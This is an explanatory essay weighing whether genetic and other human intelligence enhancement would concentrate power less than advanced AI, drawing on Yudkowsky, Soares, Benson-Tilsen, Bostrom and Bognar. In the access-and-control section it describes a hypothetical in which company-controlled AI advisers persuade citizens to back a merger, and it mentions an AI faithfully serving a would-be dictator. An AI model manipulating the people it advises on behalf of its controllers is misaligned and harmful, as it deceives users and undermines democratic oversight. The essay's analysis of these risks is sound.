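# Would Enhancing Human Intelligence Concentrate Power Less Than Advanced AI?

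## Enhanced people, advanced AI and what it means to concentrate power

Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence propose making humans more intelligent instead, or at least first. This might leave important decisions in more or fewer hands than advanced AI would, and it isn't obvious that smarter people would want what everyone else wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the world to shut down the companies at the frontier of AI. They hope biotechnology can then produce researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who would spend years or decades on the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI system that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares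 think today's scientists can't dependably tell a real solution from one that only sounds clever. They consider enhancement the most promising of several paths that avoid AI, but they are very unsure that it would work.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. In June 2025 it gathered about 100 investors, scientists and prospective parents in California. He thinks AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), and he hopes a more intelligent next generation would have a better chance of preventing that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, set aside $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for human self-enhancement as an "alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI".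 It budgeted the same amount that year for work on AI and freedom, including ways to avoid "concentrations of authority".

Enhancement raises the same worry about authority. In a May 2025 editorial described by Undark, the leaders of three gene and cell therapy societies warned that enhancing a privileged few could start a new branch of human evolution. Even Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may reasonably fear a power grab by a team of engineered geniuses.

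### IQ and polygenic scores

Enhancement, or human intelligence amplification, is any method that makes a living person more intelligent, or a future person more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. This includes preventing lead poisoning, but the argument about power mostly concerns strong enhancement, a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points or more, which would take an average person to genius level.

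An IQ test ranks a person's performance on reasoning problems against other people's. Test-makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, two standard deviations above the average, and one in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations above.

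Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" amplification to mean something much rarer. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. No test could measure such a person, since there is nobody to compare them with, so the number expresses an ambition.

Most of the genetic routes to enhancement depend on polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic effects to predict a trait. Researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people, look for places where a variant goes along with slightly more of the trait, and estimate the size of each effect. For one person the score is then

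score = (effect of variant 1 × copies carried) + (effect of variant 2 × copies carried) + …

where the number of copies is 0, 1 or 2. The effects are tiny. The geneticist Ralph Porneso gives the example of height in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026): a single variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy, so the score becomes informative only when it sums a great many of them.

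Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic score that accounts for a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which is a correlation of about 0.35. Among people with identical scores, IQ would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the general population. Porneso puts the typical figure across traits at around 10%, and adds that people with top scores commonly have quite average traits. Scores also predict less well for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used Europeans. A score can still help in choosing among embryos, but these weaknesses limit the benefit to a buyer.

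### What companies sell and what remains hypothetical

Embryo selection is the only one of the five main routes to enhancement that companies sell as a way to have a more intelligent child. A couple has in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory sequences DNA from each embryo, and the parents choose which one to implant by comparing polygenic scores. Porneso names four American companies that offer this (Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid) and says their predictions include height, IQ and type 2 diabetes. In December 2026 Nucleus was advertising tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, eye colour and "even intelligence", according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

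The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even for disease, and its ethics committee wrote in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits. The pool of customers is small in any case. IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, and Porneso thinks the method suits people who can produce ten or more viable embryos, which rules out many of the infertile couples who need IVF.

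Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that forms it, so that the change reaches every cell of the child and passes to the child's descendants. It has happened at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for the editing.

The obstacles are partly technical and partly legal. Editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place or alter only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implantation. A rider that Congress attaches to spending bills every year also stops the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Two start-ups with plans for edited babies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, according to a WIRED article that the Center for Genetics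 and Society excerpted. In September 2026, a successor to Manhattan Genomics, Origin Genomics, was still testing repairs to disease genes in cells, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

Editing embryos for intelligence is further off, because so many genes contribute to the trait. Benson-Tilsen hopes to get around this by repeatedly selecting cells or chromosomes in the laboratory to assemble a whole genome with many favourable variants. He says the main bottleneck is that nobody yet knows how to give a cell with such a genome the epigenomic state (the chemical marks that determine which genes are active) it needs to develop into a healthy baby. He calls the whole family of techniques reprogenetics. In *New cause area*, written as TsviBT (2026), he defines this as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children,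 which includes embryo selection as well as editing.

Gene editing in adults would make the same kind of change to their brain cells. Gene therapy already exists for some illnesses. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, won American approval in 2023, and doctors in Philadelphia have corrected a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver cells. Nobody has an equivalent for intelligence. Getting a gene editor into enough of the brain is hard, editors can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

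A brain-computer interface links a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Using one to raise intelligence remains hypothetical, and Benson-Tilsen is sceptical of the usual version because nobody knows how to write software whose output would help a mind think. He sees more promise in using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or to connect two people's brains. In 2024 he put existing implants at under 10,000 connections and guessed that connecting parts of one brain would take more than a million to have a large effect. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

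Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, and then improving the program. This is the most speculative of the five. It also differs from the other four because an emulated person would be software, which an operator could speed up, inspect and copy. Benson-Tilsen thinks even partial success would be dangerous, since it could amount to a major advance in AI.

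### Advanced AI in late 2026

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). By December 2026 AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics, were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. Advanced AI would need broader abilities than these, and current abilities remain uneven, but the gap is much smaller than it was even a year ago. No strongly enhanced humans exist, so any claim about how they would behave is an extrapolation from ordinary people, whereas claims about advanced AI can at least start from systems in daily use.

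### Access and control

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people make the important decisions, with fewer checks on them. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world today is far from that. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and by 80,000 Hours' figures no company earns as much as 1% of world output. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

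Unequal ability is different from concentrated power. A country whose people differ greatly in intelligence could still settle its affairs through elections and courts, and a dictator could rule over people of equal ability. The link between ability and power depends partly on who has access to a capability and partly on who controls it, which people often confuse. Access means being able to use or receive a technology, while control means being able to direct, change, copy or withdraw it, regardless of who uses it.

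A billion people may have access to an AI model, but one company controls it and can alter or withdraw it overnight. A genetic enhancement might reach only a few thousand children, but nobody could take it back from them, and the company that sequenced the embryos would have no control over the adults they became.

According to Undark, experts warn that edits would be difficult to remove or contain once they entered the human population. That is a danger, but it also means that no firm or government could switch the enhancement off.

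Wide access to AI can even hide the fact that a few people control it. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which nearly everyone has a personal AI adviser, but a handful of executives control the best systems and the public gets limited consumer versions. When a president tries to block a merger between the two companies behind most of the advisers, citizens ask their advisers about the merger and get persuasive arguments for it.

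How much AI or human enhancement concentrates power depends on the form it takes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and the developer can't recall the copies. A brain implant that relied on its manufacturer for software would give the manufacturer some control over a person's mind, leaving that person in a worse position than any chatbot user. An emulated person would be even more exposed. With genetic enhancement, control over the person ends at birth, but companies and governments would still decide who could buy the next enhancement.

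### Misalignment in machines and in people

An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what the people it affects want or need. Writers on AI use the term for machines, but it also fits a tyrant. David Althaus applies it to people in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, where the two sources are malevolence and ideological fanaticism. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives, but they accept that a milder problem remains whenever people who act on behalf of others have interests of their own.

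An agent can also be aligned with one person and misaligned with everybody else, like an AI system that faithfully obeys a would-be dictator. Solving the technical alignment problem would therefore not by itself settle who ends up in charge, and might make a human power grab easier. Enhancement carries a further risk of value drift, a change in a mind's values caused by the process that makes it more capable. Benson-Tilsen rates that risk much higher for emulation than for the other routes, because engineers would have to fill many gaps in the copied brain by trial and error.

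### Where people disagree

People who compare the two technologies take four main positions:

1. Enhancement keeps power spread out, because enhanced people would be separate individuals whom nobody owns or can copy, while a few companies or governments could command millions of AI systems.
2. Enhancement would create a hereditary elite, because rich families would buy it first and hand it down.
3. AI would spread power more widely than enhancement, because a company can offer the same model to billions of people at once.
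4. The choice is unreal, because advanced AI will arrive before enhanced children grow up, or because people will enhance themselves by merging with AI.

D'Agostino (2026) argues in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't afford, which gives some basis for the fear of an enhanced elite. There is also some support for the hope that AI will even out differences in ability. Even 80,000 Hours, which is alarmed about AI, accepts that competition between AI companies could do this by putting ever smarter models in consumers' hands.

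Much of the disagreement is about five questions. The first is how much smarter enhancement could make anyone, since a gain of a few IQ points would be unlikely to create a ruling class. The second is who gets expensive medical technologies and how soon others follow, since a ten-year lead is very different from one that widens with each generation. The third is whether higher intelligence brings power over others or mostly better exam results and a good salary. The fourth is whether a ruler could do without other people's cooperation. Even a brilliant dictator needs soldiers and officials, though enough AI systems might replace them. The fifth is whose aims anyone could trust, those of an enhanced person or those of a machine and whoever directs it.

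## The case that enhancement keeps power spread out

Yudkowsky, Soares, Benson-Tilsen and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI for many years, all want enhanced humans to come before advanced AI. Their main fear is that AI will kill everyone, so they have written far more about extinction than about who would run a world with enhanced people. But their proposal would clearly affect power too, because it would put the extra intelligence into many separate human beings.

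### From smarter researchers to a pause on AI

In the early 2010s, people who worried about AI were already arguing over whether to work on safe AI directly or to first make smarter people who could do it. The case for smarter people was that a dangerous AI is probably easier to build than a safe one. Suppose researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could stumble on a dangerous superintelligence after a few decades of trial and error, but a safe one would take a large team with IQs above 200. Then ordinary researchers would build the dangerous one first. Sceptics thought that ordinary clever people could solve the safety problem in 50 to 150 years if nobody was racing them, and that these people lacked good judgement more than IQ. Yudkowsky had earlier questioned whether enhancement would be easier or safer than building a safe AI, though he said he might switch jobs if someone found a technique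 that was.

At least one idea from that period was to keep enhancement secret and give it only to people working on safe AI, which would have concentrated power badly. Even people who raised this idea thought it would be very hard to carry out.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described enhancing biological brains as perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligent machines. He didn't think enhanced people could keep up with the machines. He expected them to make machines overtake us sooner, since smarter people would do better computer science, but he thought this was worth accepting to have more competent people in charge of the transition. He took a similar view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought biological enhancement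 might produce a weak form of superintelligence on its own and could also speed up AI.

If smarter people would hasten AI, someone has to hold AI back while they grow up, so the current plan adds a pause. Dai thinks the most promising approach is to encourage both a pause and genetic enhancement. The enhanced humans would then solve AI safety, including "metaphilosophy", roughly the question of how philosophy works and how anyone can tell when it has reached a right answer. After that, they could hand the remaining philosophical problems to a superintelligent AI or decide what to do themselves.

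Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, that smarter people would write better treaties, government policies and professional rules, even if they never solved alignment. They add that faster progress in science and medicine would weaken the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, makes the same point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), arguing that nobody needs to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses are already curing cancer.

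Enforcing a pause for decades would take a good deal of power. Benson-Tilsen observes in the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, that governments can detect large training runs because big data centres use so much energy and so many chips. But people can do theoretical AI research on an ordinary computer, and to pause that too, governments would have to watch what people did on their own machines. Such surveillance would also concentrate power, which counts against the plan.

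Little money has gone into enhancement so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for human self-enhancement is worth $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of what the fund expected to distribute that year. The fund invited both companies and charities to propose technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. It planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published a list of awards.

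Benson-Tilsen is one of several people advising the fund on which applicants to support in this round. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), he says he is mainly interested in strong enhancement and favours reprogenetics. This approach would copy genetic variants already associated with high intelligence, so nobody would first have to work out how the brain produces intelligence. He also lists social questions he would like applicants to study, including how to make sure enhancement is widely accessible.

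### Why people are harder to command than programs

The claim that enhancement would spread power rests mostly on the fact that each enhanced mind would belong to a separate person, with parents, friends, a career and political opinions. An enhanced scientist could resign, talk to a newspaper or join a rival. A ruler who wanted a thousand enhanced advisers would have to win over a thousand people and keep them loyal, while a ruler who controlled an AI system could run a thousand copies of it.

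Separate people don't always act independently. Benson-Tilsen worries that governments that forced enhancement on people might also force them to do AI research, and that the first parents to use enhancement might be unusually inclined to enlist their children in a cause. But neither governments nor parents could be sure of succeeding. Many parents have tried to raise a child to serve a cause, and the child came to hate it.

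Nobody can copy a person, either. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists copying as an advantage of digital minds, and it is among the most important for power. An operator could make as many copies of a digital mind as the hardware allowed, and they could all work towards the same goals. Cloning a brilliant scientist would duplicate only the DNA. The clone would still have to grow up, and would become a different person, as identical twins do. A particular enhancement method might push a whole generation's interests or values in one direction, a risk Benson-Tilsen mentions, but those people would still differ from each other far more than a thousand copies of one mind would.

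The human skull also limits how far ahead anyone could get. By Bostrom's comparison, electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and their owner can keep adding more of them. An enhanced person would have one brain of roughly the usual size and speed. This limit isn't completely fixed. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord point out that the birth canal and the energy needs of a large brain used to constrain brain size, and that caesarean sections and plentiful food have eased both constraints. Electrodes that joined several brains might loosen the limit further, but no one has proposed a biological route to anything like a data centre.

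Finally, children take about two decades to grow up. Teachers, voters and legislators would have time to adjust to an enhanced generation, while an AI company can release a new model to all its users in a day. One estimate in the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years, but society would still have the length of a childhood to decide what to do.

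This last safeguard exists only for methods that act on embryos, eggs or sperm. If gene editing or implants worked in adults, people who were already powerful could become more intelligent without waiting for anyone to grow up. Methods that work in adults are also the most likely to arrive before advanced AI, so people who want enhancement quickly have a reason to prefer methods that give society less time to adapt. Brain emulation would offer none of these protections.

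### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's quickest argument for enhancement has three steps:

1. Making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were the best one for avoiding that risk.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

He adds that this isn't a proof. It applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord designed to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Their evidence for the bias includes a survey of Californian electricity customers. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred to keep what they had, and fewer than 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. But 58% of those with unreliable service preferred to keep theirs.

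When someone thinks that raising a certain quantity would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think this would be bad too, they are claiming that the quantity is now at a local optimum, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a typical curve are like that, so they need to explain why the present level is one of them.

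Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons to keep human intelligence at its current level. Evolution might already have produced the best level, but it did so for life on the savanna, and it selects for having descendants rather than for living well. Adjusting schools and laws to smarter people would take resources, but society would only have to do it once and would keep the benefits. Enhancement might have terrible unforeseen consequences, but it might also have wonderful ones, and smarter people might be better at preventing other disasters.

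They reinforce the point with a story. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the loss. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. Hardly anyone would favour adding fresh poison to prevent this, so it's hard to see why the same gain would have been bad without the accident.

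I see no easy answer to this when the improvement is safe, cheap, modest and given to everyone, which is the case Bostrom and Ord mostly have in mind.

"Strong enhancement for some people" is a different proposal, and the test is less informative about it. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlook one way of answering it.

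They do consider the case in which only the rich can afford enhancement, and ask whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. They argue that anyone who says no, but still opposes enhancing the wealthy, has to explain why the current intelligence of the wealthy is exactly right. They add that it would have been foolish to forbid teaching people to read when only elites had access to education.

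A person who worries about power cares more about the gap in ability between people than about the average, and the reversal test can be applied to that gap. Many egalitarians would say that a wider gap would be worse than the present one and a somewhat narrower gap would be better. They aren't treating the present as an optimum, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord also concede that equality can be at a local optimum, since society becomes less equal if a person of average welfare becomes either better or worse off.

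Benson-Tilsen raises another objection to his own argument. Laws, professions and informal norms have adapted to people of roughly the present intelligence. A sudden change could disrupt them, even if a society that had grown up with smarter people would do better. That is some reason to think the status quo is special, and it is a stronger reason if the change is faster and more uneven.

### Helping the majority restrain the few

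The argument that bears most directly on power concerns how societies keep dangerous people in check. Benson-Tilsen says that most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but some try anyway, and that the usual human remedy is for a strong moral majority to regulate the people who deviate. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Majorities with firm moral views usually manage to restrain the minority who defy them.
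2. A technology that makes everyone more capable makes the majority better at this, and may also improve its opinions about what is moral.
3. Enhancement would make everyone more capable if everyone could get it.
4. So widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain dangerous people.

This would apply to a would-be dictator as much as to a reckless AI researcher. But the argument holds only "IF it is made widely available" (Benson-Tilsen's capitals). If few people have access to enhancement, a deviant minority might capture the technology and use it to get around the law, or the people who have it might begin to deviate. Someone who expects enhancement to stay expensive should therefore treat the same reasoning as an argument against it.

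In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes open access. He thinks that choosing who deserves enhancement would be mostly infeasible and would cause justified conflict, and that society has a strong claim to equal access to reprogenetics once the expensive early stages are over. He considers open access the stricter test of his view, because supporters can't promise that only good people will get enhancement. That may be true for extinction risk, but open access is the easy case for power, because it excludes restricted access, the danger that critics worry about most.

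Even with open access, enhancement would reach most people slowly. Reprogenetics does nothing for people already alive, so the voters, judges and police who had to restrain an enhanced minority would themselves be unenhanced for decades. Even if clinics enhanced every American baby conceived by IVF, only about one baby in 38 would benefit, and enhanced people would make up a much smaller share of the electorate.

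Benson-Tilsen also suspects that regulation would gain less from extra intelligence than research would. Passing a law against something dangerous takes persuasion, legwork and time, and brilliant ideas do little to speed up the process. He compares the contest between regulators and researchers to tax evasion and media piracy, where rule-breakers can get so far ahead that the authorities lose control.

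### Whether good outcomes need more ideas

Some people object that enhancement would help villains as much as anyone else. Benson-Tilsen replies that doing good is harder than doing harm and so has more to gain from intelligence. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It's easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable power from it. The argument can be set out as follows:

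1. In difficult areas, good results take more understanding than bad ones.
2. Some of the most important problems, such as building a safe AGI or designing a government, allow only one or a few attempts, so people can't solve them by trial and error.
3. Intelligence provides the understanding and foresight that such problems require.
4. So more intelligence helps people achieve good outcomes more than it helps them cause bad ones.

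This argument is persuasive about crude destruction, but to seize power and keep it, a plotter has to work out whom to recruit, what to do first and how to keep the army loyal afterwards. Plotters also tend to get only one attempt, because a failed coup ends in prison or worse. By the argument's own logic, would-be dictators are short of good ideas too, and enhancement would supply them. Settling the matter would require showing that defending a constitution takes more ingenuity than overthrowing one. That might be true, but the examples of the surgeon and the nuclear pile don't show it.

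Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that research on making AI more powerful might gain more from added intelligence than alignment research would. Researchers building more powerful systems can run many experiments at once, and one good idea often leads to several others. Alignment researchers learn less from experiments, must do more of their work in sequence, and depend more on traits such as patience and humility that have less to do with IQ. He lists this as a possible reason for worry, and doesn't endorse every reason on the list.

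On this account, alignment benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, while work on more powerful AI also benefits from a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. If so, the plan's two aims are in tension, because a modest gain shared by everyone would do most to keep power spread out, but a small group of extremely intelligent people would do most for alignment.

### A first generation that everyone trusts

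Under the heading "Concentration of power", Benson-Tilsen writes that if a large early cohort gained a lot from enhancement, its members might form a fairly cohesive community. They could all make the same mistakes, particularly about AI, and be slow to notice one another's flaws. Society and the members themselves might trust the group too much. The members might also be especially good at persuading everyone else, wrongly, to let them build AGI.

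Nobody in this scenario has to want power. People would give it to the cohort because the cohort seemed to know best, and the cohort would accept it for the same reason. This is uncomfortably close to what supporters hope for. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen imagines many people who are obviously smarter and better informed than today's AI researchers, nearly all saying that AGI is too dangerous to build, until the researchers become discouraged. That works only if people defer to the smartest group. Dai's plan goes further, since one version lets the enhanced humans decide what to do next.

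Very intelligent people disagree with each other. Some of the cleverest people alive are building advanced AI while others are trying to stop them, and it would be surprising if another 30 or 50 IQ points brought them all to the same view. Enhanced people would also be few and easy to identify. They would have grown up among unenhanced relatives, teachers and friends, and would have no power to override anyone else's vote.

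Excessive trust in a cohesive group of minds is a danger with both enhancement and AI, but it's probably greater with AI. A million copies of one model would almost certainly share a blind spot, while a thousand enhanced people only might.

Benson-Tilsen's general reply to such objections is that fixing society's failings is itself a hard problem that more brainpower would help solve. That is less reassuring when the failing is too much trust in the people with the brainpower. It would be safer to spread the first enhanced children across many countries, families and professions, and to make enhancement available to others before those children were old enough to hold power. Neither would happen automatically, and if only the first cohort could afford enhancement for their own children, their advantage would pass to the next generation.

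## The case that enhancement would create a hereditary elite

Some parents already pay to choose embryos by predicted intelligence. If such methods became powerful, families that could afford them might use them in every generation, until their descendants formed a class that nobody else could enter.

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton University, imagined such an elite in *Remaking Eden* (1997). In his future America, about a tenth of the population carries purchased genes and controls the economy and the media, while most other people do low-paid work. The two classes, which Silver called the "Gene-enriched" and the "Naturals", eventually become separate species. Silver was fairly optimistic about genetic engineering, but his opponents took the scenario as a warning. GM Watch's *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), a hostile commentary from a campaign against genetic modification,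 describes the Gene-enriched as "a genetic aristocracy".

Others worried about democracy. Maxwell Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin, in *Access to the Genome* (1998), proposed a lottery to give poorer families some chance at enhancements. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) what would happen to political rights once we could "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, has similar fears. *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* (Darnovsky and Hosman, 2017), on the group's website, warned of a new era of eugenics, with new kinds of inequality, discrimination and conflict. Darnovsky and Hosman counted more than 40 countries that formally prohibit changes to the human germline.

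### From a purchase to a ruling class

The philosopher Greg Bognar finds the extreme version of this future hard to take seriously. As Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, points out, an evil mastermind would do better to build drones and other machines than to breed human beings, who fall ill and tend to rebel. But a milder version needs no mastermind. It could go like this:

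1. Rich parents buy enhancements that other parents can't afford, and their children do better at school and at work.
2. Those children grow up and pass on both the genes and the money to their own children.
3. Enhanced people mostly marry each other, which keeps the genes within a small group.
4. The group turns its wealth and ability into political influence.
5. It uses that influence to decide who can have the next enhancement, and reserves the best ones for its own families.

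Nobody has to intend a caste until the group starts to keep other people out.

Bognar objects that people who start by supposing the rich will buy enhancement tend to assume what they need to show. If a technology gave a few families a large advantage, voters would presumably notice, and the government could ban it or pay for everyone to have it. Anyone who predicts a hereditary elite therefore has to explain why the government would do neither. The rich might already have too much influence, or public funding might come decades late.

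Even free access might not prevent a caste. Bognar imagines a liberal democracy in which enhancements are safe, effective and available to everyone, but many citizens distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Some think that genes define human nature, so editing a child's genes would take away the child's dignity. Others assume that natural things are safe and artificial ones are dangerous. Politicians exploit these suspicions, as some did with mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Educated and trusting families use the technology, and their descendants pull further ahead each time a new enhancement appears. In time, the families that refused become an underclass.

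Refusal on this scale is quite plausible. In a 2016 poll listed in the US National Academies' *Enhancement*, a chapter on genome editing, only 11% of respondents thought it should be legal to change unborn babies' genes to improve their intelligence or physical characteristics. Attitudes might soften, as they did towards IVF, but probably not in every community at once.

Bognar suggests that a liberal state might have no duty of justice to correct the resulting inequality, because the people at the bottom chose it. This argument seems right for the first adults who refuse enhancement, but it's much less convincing for their unenhanced children, who didn't refuse anything and can't change the decision later.

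### Regression to the mean

Inheritance is less reliable than the two-class story suggests. Very intelligent parents usually have children who are less exceptional than they are, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the genetic effects parents pass on account for half of the variation in IQ, parents who both score 130 will have children who average about 115, because about half of the parents' advantage came from other causes, such as luck. Ordinary elites lose some of their advantage this way in every generation.

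An elite that bought its genes would lose less of its advantage from one generation to the next. Suppose each member of the couple would have scored 100, and edited genes added 30 points. All of that advantage is genetic, so if the effects of the edits add up, their children will average about 130. The advantage would shrink mainly when enhanced people married unenhanced ones. A child with one enhanced parent would gain 15 points on average, and if that child also married someone unenhanced, their children would gain 7 or 8.

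If a family buys nothing more, the share of its advantage that it keeps in each generation is

(1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between spouses' genetic advantages. If people ignore enhancement when they choose a spouse, r is 0, and after four generations the family has about 6% of its original advantage. If r is 0.8, which would take a very exclusive class, it still has about 66%. So marriage within the class could preserve an advantage for a century or so, but it would gradually leak away unless the family went on buying.

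There might not be a clear boundary between classes. Bognar accepts the objection that parents would choose different combinations of enhancements, with most people somewhere in the middle, but replies that the distance between top and bottom would still grow as new enhancements appeared.

### Political influence and the next enhancement

Bognar notes that many countries have wide gaps in health without similar gaps in civil liberties. He also sets out the opposite view, that people with radically different abilities can't remain political equals for long because differences in opportunity and wealth turn into entrenched power. This prediction is untested, since no society has had a class with a large, purchased genetic advantage.

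Enhanced people's abilities might also become so different that they could no longer sympathise with unenhanced people. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, lists this among several ways in which enhancing some people could harm others. Another is competition for places and jobs, though he doesn't think all competitive harm is wrong. In his example, a student who can't afford the latest textbook takes a cognitive enhancer that her richer classmates aren't using. This makes her classmates less competitive, but they had an unfair advantage to begin with. The same enhancement could weaken an elite or strengthen it, depending on who got it first.

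Even Silver's elite would be large. A tenth of Americans is more than 30 million people, and they would own rival companies and support rival parties. Far fewer people would share power than in a democracy where everyone has a say, but far more than if a few executives controlled the best AI systems. The elite would become much more dangerous if a small part of it gained control over enhancement.

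The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that governments can restrict what doctors and surgeons provide, because both need licences. He has in mind rules that would protect the public, but an elite that wrote the rules could use them to shut everyone else out of enhancement. That would take time, since the first enhanced children would be at least 40 or so before many of them held high office. A ruling caste wouldn't exist before then, though rich parents might pressure politicians in the meantime.

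### What the unenhanced would gain

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a reason why enhanced people might want others to be enhanced too. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares enhancement to education and information technology, which made people more productive and benefited many who never went to university or owned a computer. As Douglas summarises the argument, more productive people would lower prices, speed up science and help the world deal with pandemics and climate change. Sparrow discusses another part of the argument, which Buchanan calls network effects: one person's enhancement can become more valuable when others are enhanced too. Reading, for example, is more useful where many people can write.

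Elite parents would therefore have a reason to restrict enhancement if they mainly wanted their children to get into the best universities, because every other enhanced child would be a competitor. They would gain from wide access if they wanted cures for diseases or better colleagues, and most parents want these things as well as good university places for their children.

Buchanan's argument is a strong answer to the fear that unenhanced people would become poor. Bognar connects it to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequality can be just if it benefits the worst off and everyone has a fair chance of success. Enhancement could plausibly benefit the worst off, but Bognar thinks it would make a fair chance for everyone very hard to maintain.

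A population can get richer and have cheaper medicine without gaining a vote or any other way to remove its rulers. Sparrow also doubts that the gains would spread as widely as Buchanan hopes. He accepts that technology has raised most people's welfare, but argues that its effects have been very uneven, and that rich countries cut back their welfare programmes during a period of rapid progress.

Cooperation can also give capable people a reason to exclude others. In Sparrow's example, adults playing bridge can no longer enjoy the game if they let a small child join. Enhanced people might feel the same way about sharing a company or a parliament with unenhanced people.

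### Whether enhanced people could claim the right to rule

Societies already restrict some people's freedom because of their mental abilities. Children can't vote, and a court can appoint a guardian for an adult with a severe intellectual disability. In "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks whether enhanced people could justify ruling the rest of us on the same grounds.

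In extracts quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Future Incompetence*, Wikler starts by observing that someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but become incompetent after moving to a city. The person's mind hasn't changed, but the city is harder because the majority has arranged it to suit people like themselves. When the person can't cope, the state supervises them and takes away some of their rights to prevent serious harm. A humane state leaves them as much freedom as it safely can, but it doesn't recognise a right to live in a society simple enough for everyone to manage.

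If enhanced people arranged society to suit themselves, contracts, pensions and medical decisions might become too complicated for anyone else to handle, and unenhanced people could ruin themselves by mistake. Wikler asks whether enhanced people would then be within their rights to take away ours, presumably with humanitarian intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes." He also wonders whether we object to this only because we would be the ones under supervision.

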